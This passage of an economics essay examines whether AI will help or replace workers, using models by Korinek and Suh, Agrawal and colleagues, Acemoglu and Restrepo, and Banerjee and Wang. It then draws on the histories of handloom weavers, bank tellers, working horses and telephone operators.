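All these arguments require people to keep some essential task. Korinek and Suh find that this can last forever only if task complexity has no upper limit. However complex the tasks that machines learn to do, there must be more complex ones that only people can do.

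An endless supply of harder tasks is necessary in their model but not sufficient. Labor also has to stay scarce, which it does only while

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where *K*/*L* is the amount of capital per worker and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker would. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, keeping labor scarce takes more than 9 units of capital per worker, and at 99 percent it takes more than 99. Wages can therefore rise forever only if the human share of tasks shrinks more slowly than capital grows. This is what Korinek and Suh mean when they say that the tail of complex tasks must be thick enough.

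Under illustrative parameters, capital eventually grows by 18 percent a year, because machines do nearly everything and can produce more machines. If the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year, about what advanced countries have experienced over the past century. If it shrinks by 9 percent a year, wages grow by 18 percent. Faster automation than that slows wage growth, to 12 percent when the share shrinks by 12 percent a year. If the share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages collapse to what a machine earns for its owner.

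Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", there is always a harder task, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output rise together. Two other scenarios have a hardest human task, which machines can do after 20 years in one and 5 in the other, the ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In both, wages collapse before automation is complete, and in the faster one they do so after about three years. In the fourth, wages also collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year.

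The main reply to the complement view is that the brain's finite capacity limits the tasks people can do. Once machines can do all of them, no amount of saving and investment can prevent wages from collapsing. Workers might have little warning. With the parameters above, when machines can do a share Φ of tasks, the highest wage that unlimited capital could support is proportional to 1/(1 − Φ)². At 90 percent of tasks, this ceiling is 100 times the wage under full automation, and at 99 percent it is 10,000 times. When machines can do the last task, the ceiling drops to the full-automation wage. Wages in the simulations fall earlier because capital grows too slowly, but an economy with plenty of capital could appear to confirm the complement view until just before full automation.

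Even an endless range of tasks does not protect wages if production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The fixed supply limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation. When Korinek and Suh rerun their "business as usual" scenario with a fixed input that receives 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25. They find, however, that automating research can raise wages even after a collapse, because it speeds up technical progress. They do not combine the two effects in one model.

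An endless range of tasks would not protect everyone either. If workers differ in the most complex task they can manage, machines overtake the less skilled first. In one version of the model, a shrinking fraction of workers earns ever-higher wages while everyone else earns only as much as a machine. This version treats skill as fixed, so workers can't retrain as Autor's worker with the shovel could by learning to drive an excavator.

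Strong complementarity between tasks does not guarantee people a permanent role either. *Data-Driven Automation* assumes that data can improve machines without limit. In its model, the economy approaches full automation even when every task depends closely on the others, because machines eventually become productive enough to take over any given task. This happens slowly, with the share of tasks that people perform falling in the long run as a power of time instead of by a constant percentage each year. In the simplest case, if people still did half of all tasks in year 10, they would do a quarter in year 20 and an eighth in year 40.

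## The view that there is no fixed order

Economists who hold the third view doubt that a machine's abilities determine whether it helps workers or replaces them. Some point out that one machine can help some workers while replacing others. Others argue that the outcome depends on what firms, researchers and governments choose to build and buy, so substitution can come before augmentation.

### One worker's substitute, another's complement

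*The Turing Transformation*, a 2023 paper by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that Brookings commissioned, argues that the same technology can substitute for some workers' skills and augment other workers. One example is London's taxi drivers, who since 1865 have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets for which most studied three or four years. Navigation software now gives the same ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers lost the advantage of a rare skill, and their wages fell. But millions of people who could drive but not navigate could now carry passengers for services such as Uber. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

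Their model has a hard task and an easy task, and every finished product needs one unit of each. As an illustration, suppose a product sells for $100, and there are 100 specialists and 200 other workers. All of them work two hours and could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. Anyone can do a unit of the easy task in an hour. In the same time, a specialist can do a unit of the hard task, but the others can do only a fifth of a unit. So a specialist makes one product in two hours, while anyone else would cost $36 in wages to make a fifth of a product, worth $20. Splitting the tasks between two people wastes 30 percent of the output on coordination, so it is less profitable than hiring specialists for both. Firms therefore hire only specialists, who can bargain for up to the full $100.

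Suppose an AI can now do the hard task for $40 a unit. A worker who spends both hours on the easy task completes two units, which yield 1.4 products after the coordination loss. These sell for $140 and the AI costs $56, which leaves $84. Firms can employ all 300 workers, and if competition raises wages by the full gain, each worker earns $84.

| | Before the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People in the industry | 100 | 300 |
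| A specialist's pay for two hours | up to $100 | $84 |
| Anyone else's pay for two hours | $60, elsewhere | $84 |
| Total wages in the industry | up to $10,000 | $25,200 |

The three economists call this a Turing Transformation. Engineers built the AI to replace people at a task, but it complements two thirds of the workers. The result depends on many people lacking the rare skill. If all the workers were specialists, firms would not adopt this AI, because each worker would produce $84 after the cost of the AI instead of $100. The threat of adopting it would still weaken the specialists' bargaining position. The paper also leaves open whether the AI's owners will capture the gain. In the example, a sole supplier could raise the price to about $57 a unit and leave workers no better off than they were elsewhere.

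A technology that seems to augment people can also displace some of them. Computers gave people new abilities, but they widened inequality in the United States by helping educated workers most and displacing clerks in the middle of the pay scale.

Economists disagree about whether ride-hailing was good for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" only if it makes human expertise more valuable, and navigation software made a driver's expertise nearly worthless. Gans replies in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education also lowers the value of existing expertise. Literacy earned people less once schools taught everyone to read, but few people would call schools bad for workers.

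The taxi example is also unfinished, because Acemoglu and colleagues expect that driverless cars could eventually end the work of ride-hailing drivers. A London driver who had learned the Knowledge would then have lost the value of that skill first and the job later, with no period of help in between. An Uber driver would have had years of help from software before other software took over the driving. The order would differ between two people doing the same work, though both would lose it. Newcomers gain in the model only because the AI cannot do the easy task, and the model does not cover what happens when it can.

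### Replacement first, new work later

Technology can replace workers before it helps them, even when workers are taken as a whole. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes two effects of technology on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand when machines take over workers' tasks, and the reinstatement effect raises it when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. For example, electricians now plan and install fiber-optic networks and sensors that older buildings never had.

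Suppose an industry pays the same amount for each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so labor receives 60 percent of the income. Machines take over ten of those tasks, and labor's share falls to 50 percent. Years later, new products add 25 tasks that only people can do. People then do 75 of 125 tasks, and labor's share returns to 60 percent, but the workers who lost the original ten tasks may be unable to do any of the 25 new ones.

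Acemoglu and colleagues explain the recovery of British wages in the nineteenth century this way. Well after mechanization had ruined the hand weavers, railways, offices and new kinds of factory needed people for work that had not existed before. They also observe that labor's share of income is higher in rich countries, which automate more, than in poor ones. In 2020 it was 60.5 percent in Northern America and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa. (Rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that automation need not drive labor's share toward zero.)

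New tasks do not always appear when and where automation displaces workers. Labor's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century and has fallen since. In manufacturing it dropped from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employment grew more slowly in the three decades before their paper because of faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They infer these effects from industry-level data, without observing tasks directly. If they are right, displacement and reinstatement happen at the same time, and whichever is stronger in a given decade determines whether technology seems to be helping workers or replacing them.

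### Why researchers and firms imitate people

The balance between the effects depends partly on what people try to invent. Brynjolfsson argues that too many people try to build machines that copy human abilities, a goal he traces to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He warns of a "Turing Trap", in which workers whose labor is no longer needed also lack the political power to change their situation.

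For researchers, an existing human ability is proof that a task is possible and useful, so a professor can safely assign a graduate student to automate it. A manager who replaces a person with a machine at a known task can leave the rest of the process alone and easily measure the saving. American tax law also favors replacement. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, the government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but if only one has employees, it also collects payroll and income taxes on their wages.

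Firms may even automate when it wastes resources. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour at a very profitable firm and could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $40. The firm saves $10 an hour by switching, but the economy spends $40 to free labor worth $30 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. They also describe two apps that they guess are technically similar. One coaches custodians, many of them disabled, through their tasks, and the other monitors Amazon's delivery drivers and can dismiss them. Acemoglu and colleagues admit they cannot predict which kind of design will prevail.

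Brynjolfsson adds that imitation creates less value than invention. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had unlimited leisure, clay pots and medical treatments such as bloodletting, but nothing close to modern health or comfort, because most of the value created since then came from new goods. The example supports his point about machines that repeat existing work, but it is weaker for AI that can also invent, because such AI could have developed new goods itself.

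### When firms follow one another

A firm's best choice can also depend on what other firms do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model a local economy in which every firm can rent the same AI. The title refers to an older theory of how poor countries industrialize, in which modern factories are profitable only if many open together, because each factory's wages create customers for the others. Banerjee and Wang apply this reasoning in reverse. A firm that keeps its staff pays all of their wages, but the staff spend those wages at other firms.

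An automated firm pays for AI only when it has orders, whereas a firm with a full team has to pay that team in slow months too. In return, the team earns more from each extra customer, because people can customize the work and vouch for it. A firm keeps its full team if

κ*M* > *d* · *P*

where *M* is the size of the market, κ is the extra margin that the full team earns on each dollar of it, *P* is the team's payroll and *d* is the share of the team that AI would replace. The market *M* shrinks as other firms cut their payrolls.

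In Banerjee and Wang's central case, κ is 0.15. For every $100 of payroll, the market is worth $261 when all firms keep their teams, and local wages supply $61 of that. Suppose AI can replace 37.5 percent of a team. A firm that automates saves $37.50 but gives up the team's extra earnings, which are 15 percent of $261, or about $39.20, so it keeps its team as long as the others keep theirs. If the others all automate, the market shrinks to about $238 and the team's extra earnings fall to $35.70. That is less than the $37.50 saving, so the firm automates too. The same calculation gives the following figures for the four degrees of autonomy they consider.

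| Share of the team that AI replaces | Payroll saved | Team's extra earnings if others keep their teams | Team's extra earnings if others automate | What firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $4.00 | $39.20 | $38.80 | Augmentation |
| 16% | $16.00 | $39.20 | $37.70 | Augmentation |
| 37.5% | $37.50 | $39.20 | $35.70 | Whatever most others choose |
| 42% | $42.00 | $39.20 | $35.30 | Automation |

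In the third case, the tipping point is 52 percent. If more than that share of firms keep their teams, the rest profit by doing the same. Firms also look ahead, so from the same starting point they may all automate or all rebuild their teams, depending on what they expect the others to do. Augmentation can therefore follow substitution even if the technology doesn't change.

The range in which firms follow one another is narrow, from 35.9 to 39.2 percent of the team. Other plausible inputs move it to between 18.7 and 19.4 percent, or between 55.1 and 63.0 percent, so the thresholds are a poor guide to any real industry. Banerjee and Wang took the ratio of market to payroll from American professional services, but they chose κ for illustration and call the exercise "not a structural estimate". These figures also hold wages fixed. If wages fall as jobs disappear, rehiring gets cheaper and the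 range narrows. With the strongest wage response they report, the range starts at 37.9 percent, and the firms in the third row all keep their teams. The range would narrow further if displaced workers quickly found other local jobs.

### What limits the choice

This model's results depend on κ being positive, and better AI pushes κ toward zero. Once AI alone earns as much from an extra customer as a full team does, keeping the team only adds payroll costs, and every firm automates regardless of what other firms do. The other arguments for this view have a similar limit, since new tasks restore the demand for labor only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines.

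Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, expect machines to reach that point in virtually every job. They agree that AI will augment workers in the short run. But a person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, and they do not think societies will turn down such an advantage. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, so a better comparison is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. That precedent is more mixed than they suggest, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons after eight decades. Still, limits on automation would be harder to enforce, because weapons programs are easier to monitor than every firm's staffing decisions.

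In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues responded to this kind of argument by saying that AI able to do everything was not close, but they conceded that firms expecting it soon would see little point in tools for workers. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, answers Barnett and colleagues directly, arguing that people can still influence which technologies come first. Both replies are about timing. Taxes also affect when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, but if the cost of running the machine halves every two years, a tax that doubles that cost delays the crossover by only two years. The delay may be valuable, but it does not make the partnership between people and machines permanent.

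A different difficulty, according to Gans, is that nobody can reliably predict whether a technology will help workers. He thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. Banerjee and Wang suggest that a firm that cuts its payroll ignores the customers other firms lose as a result. They propose a subsidy for firms that keep or rebuild their teams, or a tax on automation, with extra temporary support until enough firms have switched. They see no case for either the subsidy or the tax where automation also leaves the local economy better off.

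## Cases in which help came first: handloom weavers, bank tellers and horses

British handloom weavers, American bank tellers and working horses all gained from new machines for decades, then lost much or nearly all of their work to later ones. Writers often cite these cases in arguments about AI because they fit this sequence so well, so they can't be used to judge how common it is. They are still useful for studying how long the gains lasted, what ended them, and whether the machines that first helped were the same ones that later took over the work.

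### Cheap yarn and the handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In Britain, machines transformed spinning first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, estimate that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labor in the early 1700s. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to 300 by about 1795.

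The cheap yarn raised demand for weavers. Families wove at home on handlooms, and because the trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, thousands joined it, including spinners displaced by the new machines. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver may have earned as much as 40 shillings for a four-day week. The power loom, which wove cloth in factories, eventually destroyed the trade.

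| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly pay, in shillings | Weavers in factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | up to 40 | almost none |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8.25 | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 6.25 | 56,000 |

Prices rose by about 10 percent between the early 1800s and the mid-1820s, so weavers' purchasing power fell slightly more than their pay. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of food between 1797 and 1804, but only 103 pounds between 1818 and 1825. Acemoglu and Johnson find the same collapse in records from people with no sympathy for the weavers, who were petitioning for help at the time and had a reason to exaggerate.

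The number of handloom weavers fell much later than their pay did. It was still about 240,000 in 1831, then dropped to 135,000 by 1839, 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862.

The power loom is a poor explanation for the first part of the fall in pay. Between 1806 and 1820 the weekly wage dropped by nearly 60 percent, yet in 1820 only about 4 percent of cotton weavers worked in factories. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom, though by the mid-1820s a boy with two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Another 56,000 people took up the handloom between 1806 and 1820, even as pay fell. Acemoglu and Johnson mostly blame the power loom, but their figures suggest that competition among hand weavers caused much of the early fall. Autor's real estate brokers were also hurt by competing with one another.

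The three measures of augmentation therefore turned at different times. Pay began to fall around 1800, the power loom pulled clearly ahead of the handloom in the 1820s, and employment dropped in the 1830s. Weavers stayed in the trade partly because many hated factory discipline, but mostly because they had few alternatives. Machines already did most of the spinning, and until the 1820s the cotton factories grew too slowly to take in many weavers. When the factories hired for the power looms, they preferred women and children, who cost less.

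Economists were slow to foresee this, partly because the mechanization of spinning had gone so well. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but then stopped, because anyone the machines displaced could soon find work in weaving. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought that many economists of the day concluded from this example that machinery would be equally painless everywhere.

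David Ricardo was at first one of the optimists. In 1817 he assured the economist John Barton that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man", and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he admitted that his opinions had changed considerably. In a letter that June, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work labor did, there would be no demand for labor.

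Acemoglu and Johnson believe that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on its committee on poor relief. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. The weavers' anger had helped to draw the crowd. The evidence is circumstantial, because nobody has found a moment at which Ricardo changed his mind. Other scholars have pointed to Barton's influence, although Ricardo had considered and rejected Barton's argument in 1817. Ricardo revised his view some twenty years after weavers' pay began to fall and about ten years before their numbers did.

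### Cash machines and bank tellers

Chemical Bank installed the first cash machine in the United States in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The country had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. They dispensed cash and took deposits, which had been among a teller's most common tasks. Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026) gives the cost of a transaction as 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter.

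Yet the number of tellers grew. The best-known explanation is in Bessen (2015). *Toil and Technology* reports that the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

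These figures do not add up to growth. The number of urban tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the tellers in each, so over the period it should have changed by a factor of

13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

which is a fall of 7 percent. New branches would have made up for most of the jobs that the machines removed, but not for all of them.

Both inputs also have problems. Hannan and Hanweck (2008), in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, find the same fall from about 20 to 13 per urban bank branch over the same years, but they count all employees, not just tellers. The match is so close that Bessen's figure may well include managers and loan officers too. They also show that many of the new bank branches replaced branches of savings associations, a similar kind of lender, in some cases through takeovers. The number of commercial bank branches across the country rose by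 39 percent between 1988 and 2006, but the rise was only 12 percent with savings associations included.

Twelve percent is less than the growth in the number of potential customers. The American population rose by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005, and real disposable income rose by nearly 66 percent. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Many states had restricted where they could do so, and Hannan and Hanweck associate the end of those restrictions with about 10 percent more branches in urban markets. Banks therefore had reasons to open branches even if branches had not become cheaper to run. The cash machine may still have contributed, since branches multiplied fastest where staff per branch fell fastest, but Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that either change caused the other.

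Most of the national teller counts come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the same survey for May 2007, May 2011 and May 2020. The figures for 2010, 2025 and 2035 are from the 2012 and 2026 editions of the Bureau's career guide, *Tellers*. The 1970 figure is a rounded number from the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

| Year | Tellers in the United States |
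|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 |
| 2002 | 526,750 |
| 2007 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 560,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 |
| 2020 | 423,570 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (forecast) | 294,500 |

Part of the growth in teller jobs probably came before cash machines were common. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2015), Bessen notes that total bank employment rose sharply from the 1970s to the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, and then fell through the 1990s as the machines spread. He finds that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000. Cash machines and tellers both increased over the whole period, but they did not rise steadily together, which makes it harder to credit the machines with the growth in teller jobs.

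Observers of the industry misjudged it in both directions. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, thought that cash machines might be adding to job losses from bank failures and mergers, and Craig (1997) titled an article on the decline in bank employment *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* In June 2011, President Obama still used the cash machine as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers. Bessen corrected this impression in 2015, but by then the number of tellers was already falling.

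Official forecasters also failed to predict the decline in teller jobs. In March 2012 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that there would be 567,300 tellers in 2020, slightly more than in 2010. It expected mobile banking to reduce demand for tellers, but not by nearly enough, and the count in May 2020 was about a quarter lower than the forecast. As late as October 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* cited tellers as workers who had kept their jobs after the ATM succeeded.

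### What the phone did that the cash machine did not

Oks argues that the cash machine could replace only part of a teller's work because it belonged to a system built around branches. As long as customers came to a branch, it was worth having someone there to handle what the machine could not. Banking by phone removed the reason to come. The number of bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, and Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. As fewer customers came to the counter, banks needed fewer tellers, without having to automate work such as building relationships with small-business owners.

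The timing mostly supports Oks, though the phone was probably not the only cause. He dates the decline from 2010 and says there were about as many tellers then as in 2007. But the Bureau's survey shows a fall of 10 percent between 2007 and 2011, when few people yet banked by phone. The financial crisis may explain some of this. A reader of the essay suggests another cause, online banking on ordinary computers, which was already widespread in 2005.

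Oks also overstates how far the job has shrunk. Vice President J. D. Vance had said that the United States has more tellers now than when the cash machine was invented. Oks replies that it has far fewer, citing a fall in full-time tellers from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. But with part-time tellers included, the official count for 2025 is somewhat above the rounded figure for 1970, so Vance seems to have been narrowly right. Vance's example is still misleading, because the count has fallen by 44 percent since 2007 and the Bureau expects it to keep falling.

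The cash machine may yet replace some of the remaining tellers, about sixty years after it first appeared, even though it once seemed to protect their jobs. The Bureau gives online banking as the reason for fewer branches, but it also expects fewer tellers in each branch, because newer cash machines can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks will let one teller serve customers at several locations.

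### Horses

Railways took over long-distance haulage from horses in the nineteenth century, but the number of horses still rose. Trains delivered more passengers and goods to stations than coaches and wagons had ever carried, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. Better roads and carriages made each horse more useful. On American farms, new machines such as the mechanical reaper needed teams of horses to pull them.

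Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), estimates that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, about seventy years after the first passenger railways. By 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. The decline in the United States began later and went further, from roughly 26 million horses and mules on farms in the late 1910s to about 3 million in 1960, by which time cars, trucks and tractors had taken over nearly all of the work. American farmers do not seem to have expected this, since their herds kept growing for about a decade after Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. A foal needs several years before it can do a full day's work, so anyone breeding draft horses was expecting demand to last well into the future.

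The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the 1980s, and the comparison has been popular ever since, but it has obvious limits. Unlike horses, people can own capital and live on the income, and they can vote for pensions or for taxes on machines. Horses provided little besides muscle power, whereas people who lost heavy work to engines could retrain for work that needed hands, eyes or judgment. The number of horses also fell in a way that has no human equivalent, because owners sold or slaughtered horses whose work was worth less than their feed and did not breed replacements.

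These differences protect people only as far as they have those assets and rights. Most handloom weavers had neither. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together over pay. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers later shared in the gains from industry partly because they won those rights and partly because new kinds of work appeared.

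### When the helper is not the replacement

In these cases, the workers and horses were mostly helped by one technology and replaced by another. Spinning mules made weavers prosperous but did not weave cloth themselves. Banks kept hiring tellers for decades as cash machines spread, and the smartphone that later drew customers away from branches came from a company with no interest in banking. Railways brought more horses to work in station yards, and the truck did not develop from the railway.

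These cases only partly support the idea that an assistant turns into a replacement. They show occupations that flourished alongside new machines and later shrank because of new machines, but they provide almost no evidence of a tool improving at its user's own task until the user was no longer needed. Spinning mules and railways helped by doing neighboring work cheaply, which is the only kind of help in Hanson's model, and left weaving and short-distance haulage as bottleneck tasks.

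A machine that helps workers can hasten the invention of a different machine that replaces workers, by creating a bottleneck that inventors try to remove. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how, before the power loom, improved handlooms increased the demand for yarn and encouraged people to invent spinning machines. Cheap yarn and well-paid weavers then plausibly encouraged people to invent the power loom. This pattern is harder to see with bank tellers, because companies didn't develop the smartphone to save on tellers' wages.

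The line between helper and replacement is sometimes blurred. A power loom is still a loom, and a tractor could pull much of the same equipment as a team of horses. These examples also count against the general rule Oks draws from banking, that workers lose their jobs when a new way of doing things makes their tasks irrelevant, and rarely when a machine takes over those tasks. Fields still needed plowing after 1920, and tractors took over that work from horses. The power loom is a mixed case because it took over the weaver's task but needed a factory.

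Watching the machine that helps workers may not show when augmentation will end, because something else may replace them. A weaver in 1795 could have understood the spinning mule completely without learning anything about the power loom. An economist in 2005 could have shown correctly that thirty-five years of cash machines had not eliminated tellers, but would have been wrong to conclude that the job was safe. Similarly, the fact that an AI assistant has not put its users out of work is weak evidence about what another system, or a competitor organized without those jobs, might do.

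The good years lasted a long time. Weavers had about two decades of high pay, tellers had nearly four decades of growing employment, and the good years for England's horses lasted some seventy years. Once weavers' employment began to fall, it fell quickly, by five sixths in the nineteen years after 1831. Tellers lost 44 percent of their jobs in eighteen years. The good years were so long partly because people still had to invent or perfect the replacements and then build them in large numbers.

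The same delay between help and replacement may not occur with AI. A company can use one model both as a programmer's assistant and as an autonomous agent, and much of what improves the assistant also improves the agent. AI would then be more like chess programs, which advised players and later outplayed them, than like the mule and the power loom. Oks expects little displacement while firms fit AI into existing jobs, and much more once they reorganize around it. He adds that AI, unlike electricity or the steam engine, will eventually be able to do the reorganizing itself.

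## Cases without that sequence: telephone operators, accountants and cashiers

Weavers and bank tellers did well alongside new machines for years before they lost their work. American telephone operators had no such period, because the machine that replaced them did their central task from the start. They kept their jobs for decades only because the telephone company was slow to install it. The spreadsheet, by contrast, has helped accountants for more than forty years and has not yet replaced them.

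An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a switchboard at the local exchange, where the lines of a town or district met. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that made the connection without an operator. In later versions, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of switches to connect the call to the right telephone. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

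### What happened when a city converted

By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half of its workers were operators. Most were young, white, American-born women. Turnover was so high that perhaps one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

AT&T's regional companies converted similar cities to dial service at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got it in 1924, while Lowell, a manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure how the conversions affected jobs. They reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find conversion dates, then combined the dates with complete census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the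 whole city usually converted at once, and 261 of these converted before the 1940 census. They compared employment changes in cities after conversion with changes over the same years in cities that had not converted, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

After a city converted, the number of young, white, American-born women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The fall was immediate and permanent, and it removed about 2 percent of all the jobs this group held.

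Young women who reached working age after the conversion were still about as likely to have a job as before. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5. Feigenbaum and Gross report in an earlier summary of the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (2021), that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paying ones. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small fall in employment, or a change in wages of up to 10 percent.

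Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is the reinstatement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The new jobs do not seem to have come from the dial itself. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a conversion, and the dial saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone, so it can hardly have made other firms much more productive. But in the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after conversion.

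Women who were already operators fared worse than those who came later. Historians usually lose track of women in old census records because the women changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared these women with operators in unconverted cities and with other working women from the same neighborhoods.

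Operators whose city converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators at the end of the decade, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among the women who still had jobs, those whose city had converted were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, so these effects would probably have been larger in an occupation that people seldom left.

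### Why it took ninety years

The automatic switch was not good enough for AT&T for about its first thirty years. The company began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902, but its early trials brought no real savings and no better service. The equipment did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect augmentation to come first because a faulty tool can still assist an expert. But a switch that sent calls to the wrong number would have been little help to an operator, so operators went on working without it.

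The next obstacle was that many of AT&T's other activities depended on the operator, as *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) shows. Operators timed calls, wrote the tickets used for billing, and helped callers who did not know how to reach someone. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories and numbers for people who would speak to an operator. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, and they could not dial the name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to teach the public to dial, hire people to maintain the machines, and get regulators to approve new prices. Switching a single exchange to dial service took a few minutes, but preparing for it took two or three years.

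Their model shows how such connections can make a useful machine unprofitable. Each of the firm's activities, such as billing, involves its own task and switching calls, and the two tasks cost less when people do both or machines do both. Suppose an activity costs 85 cents when people do everything, after a 15-cent saving from having people do both tasks. A switching machine saves 10 cents of labor but loses the 15-cent saving, so the cost rises to 90 cents. If the firm then automates billing too, it saves another 10 cents and regains the 15, and the cost falls to 65 cents. Automating everything is profitable, however, only if the savings cover the cost of changing every activity.

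Once AT&T knew how to convert an exchange, conversion still paid mainly in large cities. With *N* subscribers, the number of possible connections is

*N*(*N* − 1)/2

which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and more than a billion for 45,000. Manual service therefore became harder to run as a network grew, because operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard and pass more calls through one another. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that its cost rises in proportion to the possible connections, so a machine saves about a hundred times as much in an exchange with ten times the subscribers. That probably exaggerates the difference, since between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones in the country grew about tenfold and the number of calls only about sixfold. But conversions did follow city size closely. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly converted 98 percent of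 the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

Small towns waited until the equipment improved or they grew. The Depression and a wartime shortage of copper caused further delays. But some of the first companies to buy Strowger's machine were small rural ones, because they could not easily provide operators around the clock.

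AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, which could have either slowed automation or encouraged it. Regulators set prices that limited its return on capital, so it had less to gain from cutting costs, but it could also use the expense of new machines to justify higher prices. Under different rules, Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show how fast competing companies would have moved.

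### Slow adoption is not augmentation

In 1938, telephone operators in Lowell still had their jobs, almost fifty years after the invention of a machine to replace them. They kept their jobs because the machine had not yet reached Lowell, not because it had helped them.

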